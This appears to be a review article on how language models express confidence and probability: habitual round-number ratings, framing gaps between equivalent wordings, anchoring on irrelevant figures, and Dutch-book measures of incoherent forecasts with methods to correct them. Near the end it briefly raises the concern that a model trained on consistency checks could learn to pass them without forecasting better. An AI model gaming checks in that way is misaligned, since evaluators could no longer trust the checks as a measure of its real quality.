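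The change also altered the order of the answers, so it was not just a rescaling. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, token confidence was higher for the right one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The figure for stated confidence was 70%, so it looked better than token confidence after the bare question but worse than token confidence after the original prompt.

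Kim and Kang repeated the experiment with stated confidence on a 0–100 scale instead of 0.0–1.0, and the effect of the prompt was about as large, so changing the scale would not remove it. They didn't compare the two sets of ratings, so it's unclear whether the models were equally confident on both scales. They recommend that researchers report the full prompt, the scoring rules and both kinds of result, and that developers set any confidence threshold under the prompt they will use.

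In another test, Kim and Kang supplied answers and asked the models to rate them. The models gave a right answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and they rated the two the same in 46% of pairs. The wording of a right answer had a larger effect. When a trivia question had several accepted forms of the answer, the models gave the dataset's standard form 11 points more than the first alternative listed.

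### A rounded belief or a habit?

A model may favor 95 for one of two reasons. It may have a stable and fairly precise level of confidence but round it when writing a number. Or it may write 95 mostly because people often write 95 in such places, with little connection to the question. A better scale or several ratings would fix the rounding fairly easily, but in the second case no scale could recover information that the model never had.

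The best evidence for a stable belief comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which studied the internal state of Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after its answer. The model processes text in order, so its state at that point can't depend on the later request for a confidence rating. When the researchers replaced this state with one from an answer the model had rated low, its confidence rating tended to fall, and the reverse swap raised it. Other interventions at the same point affected ratings given in words, on a 0–100 scale and on a 0–9 scale, so the scales seem to draw on the same information.

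A number scale may also hide differences between answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence in the same answers on a 0–100 scale and with ten phrases. On one difficult test, more than 98% of its numerical ratings were 100. Its choice of phrase varied enough to help predict whether it would later keep the answer or replace it with "I don't know".

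But across eight models, Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted this later decision much better than it predicted correctness. The rating may therefore reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which is related to, but different from, the chance that the answer is right. That would help explain why confidence can be so stable and still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly.

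Dai and Wang think habit best explains the round numbers. In two open models, multiples of five received more than 90% of the probability on the most likely next tokens. They suggest that these numbers are common in training text, but did not examine that text. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) describes a way to do so, by comparing how much a rating is influenced by training examples about the question's subject and by examples about expressing confidence. A strong influence from the second kind would support the habit explanation.

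Some other evidence suggests that habit isn't the whole explanation. Dai and Wang reversed the scale for GPT-5.2, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence. A model that kept writing 95 would have been reporting 5% confidence, but GPT-5.2's efficiency on general knowledge fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, so it must have reversed most of its ratings. Asking for the chance that the answer is wrong would be a further test, because it also changes the wording. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that weighting the possible digits by their probabilities, instead of using only the written number, gave finer ratings that were better at identifying which answers to reject. Evidently, some information about correctness was present before the model produced a number.

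The most likely explanation is that models have some internal measure of confidence and can adapt it to a new scale, but they tend to report it using the same few numbers and adapt badly when the scale is unusual. It is unclear how precise this internal measure is.

A direct test would keep each answer fixed, as Kim and Kang did, and ask for confidence on several scales in separate conversations. The scales should differ by more than a decimal point, because a model that habitually writes "95%" could also habitually write "0.95", and agreement between the two would be weak evidence of consistency. Scales such as 60–100, 0–73 and a reversed 0–100 are better, because the numbers a model often writes on one scale rarely convert to numbers it often writes on another. Each question also needs repeated ratings. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when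 a Claude model rated its confidence several times on the same question, the standard deviation averaged 2 points on one benchmark and 13 on another.

If the model rounds a stable belief, its ratings of one answer on different scales should be compatible after allowing for rounding. If it rounds to the nearest 5, a rating of 95 on the 0–100 scale covers 92.5% to 97.5%, and 70 on the 0–73 scale covers roughly 92.5% to 99%, so one belief could produce both. Rounding also falls at different points on each scale, so averaging ratings from several scales should separate right answers from wrong ones better than averaging the same number of ratings from one scale. If the model produces numbers out of habit, the ranges would often fail to overlap, and using several scales would not improve the separation.

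## Equivalent wordings: success and failure, gain and loss

Suppose 60% of the students on a course are in group A, where 35% pass the exam, and 40% are in group B, where 55% pass. The overall pass rate is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 55 = 43%. The college could report the same results as failure rates, 65% in group A and 45% in group B. The overall failure rate is then 57%, so the pass rate is still 43%.

The two reports are different *frames*, logically equivalent descriptions of the same facts. A model asked for the pass rate should answer 43% in both cases, so the question tests invariance. The question includes all the numbers, so the model doesn't have to recall or estimate anything. An easy mistake is to average the failure rates and forget to subtract the result from 100, which gives 57%.

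Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models pairs of problems like this one. The study, from November 2026, measures the *framing gap*:

framing gap = |answer from success rates − answer from failure rates|

Answers of 43% and 57% differ by 14 points, so at least one is off by 7 points or more. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so Jhang also reports the average error.

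### Success and failure rates on five scales

The newest models in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, took part only in its first stage, which had no success–failure pairs. The pairs appeared later, in an exploratory experiment and two preregistered ones, for which Jhang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. These experiments used GPT-4o-mini and several other models, some also from 2026, but none of the leading ones.

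The exploratory experiment had three pairs of problems, with right answers of 43%, 46% and 57%. It crossed the wording with five response scales, from 0–7 to 0–100, and with four answer formats:

- a single answer
- five guesses with weights that add up to 1, scored by their weighted average
- a best guess, then five weighted guesses in ascending order
- a starting value, a shift for the evidence, and a final answer

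The table shows the average framing gap in percentage points on the four scales other than 0–100.

| Model | Single answer | Five weighted guesses | Best guess, then five | Start, shift, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.1 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 32.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 21.9 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.2 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 14.0 |

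GPT-OSS-120B, the only one of the five models that reasoned before answering, had almost no gap. A model that always got the success version right but always failed to subtract in the failure version would have an average gap of 12 points. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B had gaps close to that with single answers, but Nemotron's was too large for this error alone to explain. No format reduced the gap for every model, and the last one halved Nemotron's but more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's. Each figure comes from only 11 or 12 pairs of answers, so differences of a few points mean little.

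All five models were most accurate on the 0–100 scale. The four non-reasoning models were off by an average of 5–11 points on that scale and 13–21 points on the 0–7 scale. Dai and Wang also found that unusual ranges such as 0–73 made confidence ratings less informative.

### What the preregistered experiments found

In the exploratory results, GPT-4o-mini's gap roughly halved when it gave a best guess first and then five guesses in ascending order. The first preregistered experiment tested the two parts of that format separately on 12 pairs, using Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6. Neither part reliably changed the average gap, though ascending order raised Qwen3-8B's gap by 4.3 points. The experiment did not include GPT-4o-mini, so the format might still help that model.

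An apparent benefit of small scales also disappeared. Some problems asked models to update a probability, for example by combining how common an illness is with a test result. In the exploratory experiment, Qwen3-8B's average error on these problems fell from 33 points on the 0–100 scale to 21 on the 0–13 scale. In the preregistered experiment, switching from 0–100 to 0–13 or 0–15 raised the four models' average error by about 7 points when the problem gave percentages and by 8–12 points when it gave counts.

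The second preregistered experiment compared four ways of asking the same four models. All figures are in percentage points.

| Request | Framing gap | Error on success–failure pairs | Error on updating problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 9.22 | 7.89 | 5.05 |
| Arithmetic written out first | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Several guesses | 0.16 | 0.08 | 7.75 |
| Several guesses with weights | 4.04 | 2.13 | 10.51 |

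Asking for several guesses is a popular remedy for bad estimates, partly because studies of people have found that averaging one person's repeated estimates can improve accuracy. In Jhang's study, asking for weights as well as guesses raised the framing gap by 3.88 points (95% interval 0.67 to 8.20). The gap was 9.22 points with one direct answer and 4.04 with weighted guesses, but this drop did not pass Jhang's test for an improvement.

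The effect behind these averages differed sharply between models. Weighted guesses nearly eliminated Gemma 4's error on the pairs, cutting it by 31.5 points. The four models' errors with direct answers add up to only 4 × 7.89 = 31.56 points, so Gemma must account for practically all of that total, and the other three models were almost perfect. Jhang also recalculated the average change with each model left out in turn. Those figures imply that weighted guesses raised the error of one of these three by about 7.7 points, and that this model had a framing gap of roughly 15 points. The 95% interval reflects variation between questions, not between models, and a different set of four models could easily give a different average.

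The weighted averaging did not cause the larger gap. When Jhang took the plain average of the same guesses, the gap was 4.11 points, compared with 4.04 using the weights. Asking for weights must therefore have changed the guesses themselves, but we can't tell why from this experiment.

The harm was clearer on the updating problems, where weighted guesses had twice the average error of direct answers. The first stage of the study, which included newer models, had mixed results. In one of its tests, the prompt said that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for weighted guesses raised GPT-OSS-120B's error by 10.7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. In such a test, any guess below 100% pulls the average away from the right answer.

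Writing out the arithmetic eliminated the framing gap, much as writing out the conversion removed most of the large models' errors with unfamiliar currencies.

### The same odds as a gain or a loss

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people can make different choices when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. In October 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested language models for a similar effect in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not.

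Each model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the recommendation differed between the two versions, and how much higher the risk rating was in the loss version.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no | Rise in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
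| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

Overall, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. The loss version mostly made the advice more cautious. It turned "uncertain" into "no" 1,301 times and "yes" into "uncertain" 681 times, together 92% of the changes. The effect on the risk rating was larger when success was unlikely, at 0.54 points for a 20% chance of success compared with 0.11 for an 80% chance.

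Ordinary variation between runs can't explain this. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test with three of the models, using more conversational wording and asking each question three times. Recommendations differed in 7% of comparisons between identical prompts and 34% of comparisons between the gain and loss versions. Three people who read a sample of answers, without knowing which version each came from, also thought the answers to the loss versions made the action sound riskier.

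A model can change its recommendation without changing its estimate. The prompt states the probability, and a model could interpret both wordings as a 60% chance of success and still give different advice. Its advice also depends on how much a failure matters and how sure it must be before answering "yes". In a borderline case, a slight change in either could turn "yes" into "uncertain". The 32.4% figure therefore doesn't mean that models misread the odds a third of the time. With Jhang's pairs, by contrast, any gap is a numerical contradiction.

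A tester could tell whether the wording affects a model's estimate or only its advice by also asking for the probability of success after each version. If the estimate is 60% both times but the advice is more cautious in the loss version, the wording has affected only the advice.

### Rewriting the prompt or instructing the model

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same three models. In one, they rewrote the prompt to state both a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. In the other, they kept the original wording but told the model to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the prompt used positive or negative terms.

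| Prompt | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording only | 34.2% |
| With an instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% |
| Rewritten to state both probabilities | 6.7% |

The rewrite's apparent advantage comes from turning the gain and loss versions into the same prompt, and the remaining 6.7% is about what identical prompts produce anyway. The test therefore shows that a developer can remove the problem before the question reaches the model, provided that a program can find the probability in whatever the user wrote. It doesn't show that stating both probabilities makes the model less sensitive to wording. Zhang and colleagues tested the rewritten prompt only with success first. They also did not judge which of the two recommendations was better, because most scenarios have no agreed right answer.

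In one of Jhang's preregistered tests, correction by software also worked better than an instruction. The model was asked for the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which had to be true, and a program rescaled its answers to add up to 100%. The average error was 8.7 points when the prompt also told the model to make them add up to 100%, and 7.4 points when it didn't. Dropping the instruction did not reliably increase how often the option with the highest probability was correct.

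### "More", "less" and "equal"

A single word in a question can also bias a model towards a wrong answer. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 comparisons between two people. For example, one person cleans for 2 hours on Monday and twice as long on Saturday, and another cleans for 3 hours on each day, so both clean for 6 hours. The model had to say whether the second person's total was "more", "less" or "equal". Some prompts were neutral, some used one of these three words in a direct question, and others used one in a suggestive remark, such as that one person "often spends more".

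Shafiei and colleagues tested six models in May 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small versions of Qwen2.5. For each possible answer, they measured how often a model gave it on problems where it was wrong. Even with neutral wording at the start of the prompt, the rate for "more" ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for the smaller Qwen model. Including one of the answer words in the prompt usually made models choose that answer more often. Models rarely answered "equal" wrongly under neutral wording, but prompts with that word raised the rate to as much as 94%.

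Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved differently. Remarks with "less" raised its rate of wrong "more" answers to 51–58%, compared with 26–46% for neutral prompts and 25–28% for remarks with "more". Instead of repeating the word, it may have inferred from the remark that if the first person often spends less, the second often spends more. That inference is sensible when nothing else is known, but here the numbers determined the answer.

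Asking the models to reason in writing brought most of the error rates below 30%. Some of the remaining errors were correct calculations scored as wrong. For example, when the second person had spent more, a model might say that the first person had spent less, which is true but gives the wrong label. These errors were most common when the model had to put its reasoning and answer into a fixed format.

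### Does the choice of words carry information?

Logically equivalent phrases can give a listener different information, as Sher and McKenzie argued about human framing in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006). People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that someone has been drinking from it. On this view, a person who responds differently to "half empty" and "half full" may be drawing a sound conclusion from the speaker's choice of words.

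Units can carry information in the same way. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012), Zhang and Schwarz argue that listeners take a finer unit as a sign of a more precise estimate. If a builder says a job will take 365 days, the client may expect it to finish closer to the estimated date than if the builder had said "a year". A model that gave a narrower range after reading "365 days" would be making the same inference, which is reasonable if the builder chose the unit deliberately.

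This objection applies well to the gain–loss scenarios. A user who writes that there is a 40% chance an investment won't pay off may be worried, or may have expected better odds. A cautious adviser might take that into account, and Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation may be justified when the prompt leaves out preferences or context. But when they told the models to disregard the wording, as their second remedy, recommendations still changed in 22.8% of cases, about three times the rate for identical prompts. What the wording might suggest about the user can't justify those changes, because the models had been told to ignore it.

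The objection applies even more strongly to *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which retold moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas in ways meant to keep the facts the same. Models changed their decision 28.6% of the time on average. But one retelling turned a post "with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which changes more than emphasis and could reasonably lead a reader to judge the post differently. This kind of retelling changed 36–47% of decisions in the three main models, which had 7–8 billion parameters, compared with 18–22% for plain paraphrases. Making the consequences more vivid had no more effect than paraphrasing.

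The objection doesn't justify a framing gap in Jhang's problems, because the prompt gives all the numbers needed and its wording doesn't change the correct answer. A speaker who reports failure rates may be a pessimist, but the overall pass rate is still 43%. The same applies to comparisons of "more" and "less", and to Atta-Duncan's word problems, where a board is equally long in metres and centimetres.

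A model that knows little about a quantity could reasonably use the unit in the question as a clue to its size, and so give different estimates when the unit changes. Someone who asks how many millimetres long an unfamiliar object is probably expects it to be small, and someone who asks for a figure in millions of ounces probably expects at least a few million. At least one of the model's estimates must still be wrong, but the contradiction would not be a failure of reasoning. The unit adds almost nothing when the model already knows the quantity well, as with the distance between two well-known cities.

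A tester can remove the clue by telling the model that the unit or wording was chosen at random. Jhang did something similar with numbers in the first stage. Before estimating a quantity, the model had to say whether the quantity was higher or lower than a figure that the prompt attributed to an unrelated random-number generator. The figure was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Qwen3-8B's estimates after the high figure were typically 2.15 times those after the low one, almost as far apart as the figures. GPT-OSS-120B's estimates differed by only 3%. Asking for five weighted guesses cut Qwen3-8B's ratio to about 1.3 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's difference to 17%.

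The random figures also barely affected GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, although GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly. In another test, Jhang told the models that one of two options had been labelled the current choice at random. No model showed a confirmed preference for the labelled option, but a recommendation from an independent adviser had a large effect. Jhang did not test a prompt that left out how the label was assigned, so it is unclear whether telling the models it was random made the difference.

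## Probability forecasts that contradict each other

A model's probabilities can contradict each other just as its distances can. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and, in another conversation, a 40% chance of no rain, the two add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. This error can be detected before the weather is known. The questions differ only in wording, like the success and failure rates in Jhang's problems, but here the model has to estimate the probability instead of calculating it from given numbers.

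Other contradictions involve three or more forecasts, and a tester who checks one rule at a time could miss them. In 1937, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that covers every case.

### Bets that win whatever happens

The theorem treats each stated probability as a price. If a model gives rain a 70% chance, a bettor can buy or sell a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if it rains. With the forecasts above, the bettor sells one ticket on rain for 70 cents and one on no rain for 40 cents. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor collects $1.10, pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever the weather. Economists call such bets a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

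If the probabilities all fit one distribution, every bet at those prices breaks even on average under that distribution. Any combination of bets does too, so it can't win in every outcome. The converse can be proved by treating each set of probabilities as a point in space. The coherent sets form a solid shape with flat sides, and its corners are the possible outcomes, where every event has probability 0 or 1. If a point lies outside the shape, a flat surface separates the point from the shape, and the direction at right angles to that surface gives stakes that win at every corner.

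The words "exactly when" mean that a set of forecasts that passes the test cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same forecasts, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*.

The theorem also leads to a measure of how incoherent a set of forecasts is. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the number of $1 tickets the bettor buys on it (negative for tickets sold). Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 otherwise. Then

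guaranteed profit = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The rain bets used two tickets to win 10 cents, so the guaranteed profit is 0.05 per ticket. If every forecast can move by up to the same amount, 0.05 is also the smallest amount that can make them coherent. Moving both by five points gives 65% and 35%. At least one of the original forecasts must therefore be off by five points or more, just as √r gives a minimum error for two distances.

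In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model forecast a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833.

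A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor wins a third on one of the narrow ranges and pays out a third on the wide one. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the 0.0111 difference.

### Ten checks on forecasts of real events

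Zhu and Griffiths (2024) reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that earlier models often broke the rules of probability, in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. Later that year, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* whether such errors could be used to judge how good a forecaster is before anyone knows the outcomes.

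The researchers took questions from prediction platforms and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and asked the forecasting models each question separately. These models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models, all of which are old as of late 2026. The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

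The table lists five of the ten checks and how strongly violations of each correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What it requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
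| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and at least their sum minus 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues also measured violations by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but in a market with logarithmic pricing, which gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for an event and its opposite add up to ten points less than 100%, and forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to ten points more, but the first pair's score is more than five times as bad. They counted a check as failed if its score was at least about as bad as the second pair's. By that standard, o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

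The conditional check predicted accuracy well, but on news questions, better results on the negation check went with lower accuracy. General ability probably explains part of the overall link between consistency and accuracy, since stronger models tend to be better at both. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly lower than the correlations for the ten checks combined.

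### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose two stocks for each of 50 dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 "stock-days". They gave each model the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a given range. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations create four ranges, which combine into 14 events. They asked each question in a separate conversation. The study collected 365,100 answers, most of them from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers used for their detailed experiments.

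GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain profits this large, because the model gave four decimal places, and rounding to that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average of 0.199, so on a typical stock-day at least one of its 14 probabilities was off by roughly 20 percentage points or more.

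Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. This is partly because next-day stock returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would still score about 0.205 on these 14 events. Another reason is that the guaranteed profit depends on the worst contradiction in a set of forecasts, whereas the Brier score averages errors across all the forecasts.

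The two rankings nevertheless had a correlation of 0.91, so more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The 15 models are not independent evidence, because five are versions of Claude and three are versions of GPT-5.6. Some models may also have remembered the outcomes from training, which would have made them look both accurate and coherent and could have strengthened the correlation.

Questions that linked events more closely made the forecasts less coherent. When the researchers asked about two stocks at once and added questions such as whether both would fall sharply, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Adding a question can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets with equal numbers of questions and found that those with richer logical links were still less coherent.

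The method also works for events too far in the future for anyone to check the forecasts. For single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day.

### Irrelevant notes, grouped questions and repeated answers

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a short personal note to the question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The most harmful notes were one expressing optimism about the stock and one saying that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

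A model could reasonably treat a user's optimism as weak evidence about the stock. But evidence that raises the chance of a gain must lower the chance of no gain by the same amount, so it can't justify contradictory forecasts. The harm may have occurred because the model moved every answer towards 70%, even for opposite events, but the study did not test this.

Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent. Telling the model to count those frequencies itself and then apply its judgement made the forecasts much less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company.

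Asking about an event and its complement (the event not happening) in the same prompt reduced incoherence, but pairing events with looser logical links increased it. When the model received all 14 questions at once, incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would cause, so it could evidently give consistent probabilities when it saw the questions together. In ordinary use, however, people ask related questions on different days or in different conversations.

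Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. The guaranteed profit from averaged answers can never exceed the average guaranteed profit over the separate runs, but averaging removes only random variation. If a model always gives a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of no rain, the averages still add up to 110%.

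### GPT-5 compared with people

People often judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983 as the *conjunction fallacy*. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, March 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans from an earlier study, conducted just before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had given 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time playing a person of the same age, sex, education and home state as one of the participants.

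| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" judged likelier than A or than B | 58.5% of judgements | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% of judgements | 18.7% |
| Average gap from 100% for the two candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

People often judged "A and B" to be more likely than either A or B alone, but GPT-5 almost never did. Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 reasons about probability more coherently than people do. GPT-5's error rates were even lower on questions about unnamed candidates in the 2028 election, so knowing who won in 2020 doesn't explain the result.

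The near-perfect totals for the two candidates don't show how coherent GPT-5's forecasts would be in separate conversations. GPT-5 had its last seven answers in its context, and the six questions about single states came first, so the chance it had given Biden was always there when it gave Trump's. Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that seeing related questions together makes a model more coherent.

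A model that follows one probability rule may still break another. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases. But when the evidence for an event grew stronger, they moved their probabilities in the wrong direction in 27–47% of cases. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model designed to make decisions, on whether its probabilities for a set of alternatives added up to 100%. The violations were about twice as large with three alternatives as with two.

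Models may also have learned the answers to famous test questions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev a standard conjunction question, which compares the chance that someone has a certain job with the chance that they have that job and are an activist. Jev was right in all 500 runs, but wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version.

### Adjusting forecasts until they agree

A developer can make contradictory forecasts agree after the model has answered. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini questions related to the original one, then replaces its answers with the consistent probabilities a bettor would use to profit from the contradictions. If two wordings of a question get 50% and 60%, the new forecast is about 55%.

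This made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the checks that the program used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Contradictions can remain even on the checks used. For example, if three successive paraphrases of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, adjusting the first against the second gives about 55%, and adjusting the second against the third gives about 65%, so the two adjusted forecasts still differ by about 10 percentage points.

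A simpler method replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% can't be more likely than winning by at least 1%, and the nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both.

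This adjustment reduces the total squared error whatever the outcome. If the candidate wins by 3%, the total falls from 0.61 to 0.505. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a general proof, which extends an earlier theorem. But an individual forecast can still get worse. If the right probabilities were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct, and the adjustment made it less accurate.

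Yuan and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind contradictory forecasts can show which one to change. They trained a small Qwen model to read a group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and produce new forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original numbers. They tested the model on 1,587 questions from mid-2026 about events such as elections and market prices. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements.

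| Method | Brier score | Totals that miss 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model with no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Average of ten answers | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

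The two methods that removed every contradiction did little for accuracy or harmed it. The trained model improved accuracy more, but mostly by reading the reasoning, since removing the reward for consistency made no significant difference to the Brier score. Its accuracy advantage over the average of ten answers was also not statistically significant. Averaging helped more here than in the stock study, probably because GPT-5.1 searched the web for each answer and its forecasts varied more between runs.

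### Training a model to be coherent

A developer could train the model to avoid contradictions instead of correcting its answers afterwards. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training, because a computer can calculate it quickly without knowing any outcomes. The training questions could describe each event in several wordings, so that contradictions between paraphrases would also raise the penalty.

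Dragonevskiy tried a similar penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and it nearly eliminated contradictions between the probabilities the model gave to statements and to their negations. But in half of the training runs, the model either gave 50% to everything or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little connection with the truth. Both kinds of answer avoid the penalty. A second experiment added a reward for accurate probabilities on known facts. Most runs then stayed informative, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for a model trained only to answer correctly.

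Training for accuracy alone can also reduce contradictions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outcomes of past events. Violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but the model did worse on the negation check than before.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. This would also make the checks less useful for evaluation, since the researchers found the link between consistency and accuracy in models that had not been trained to pass them.

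### Judging a single forecast

Coherent forecasts can be completely wrong, just as consistent distance estimates can. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. No set of bets (a Dutch book) could guarantee this forecaster a loss, but anyone who bet on a smaller rise would almost certainly win. Dragonevskiy found a milder version in Qwen2.5-7B, whose forecasts had almost no contradictions within one question format but were close to 0% or 100% for nearly every question, including those about fictional people and places.

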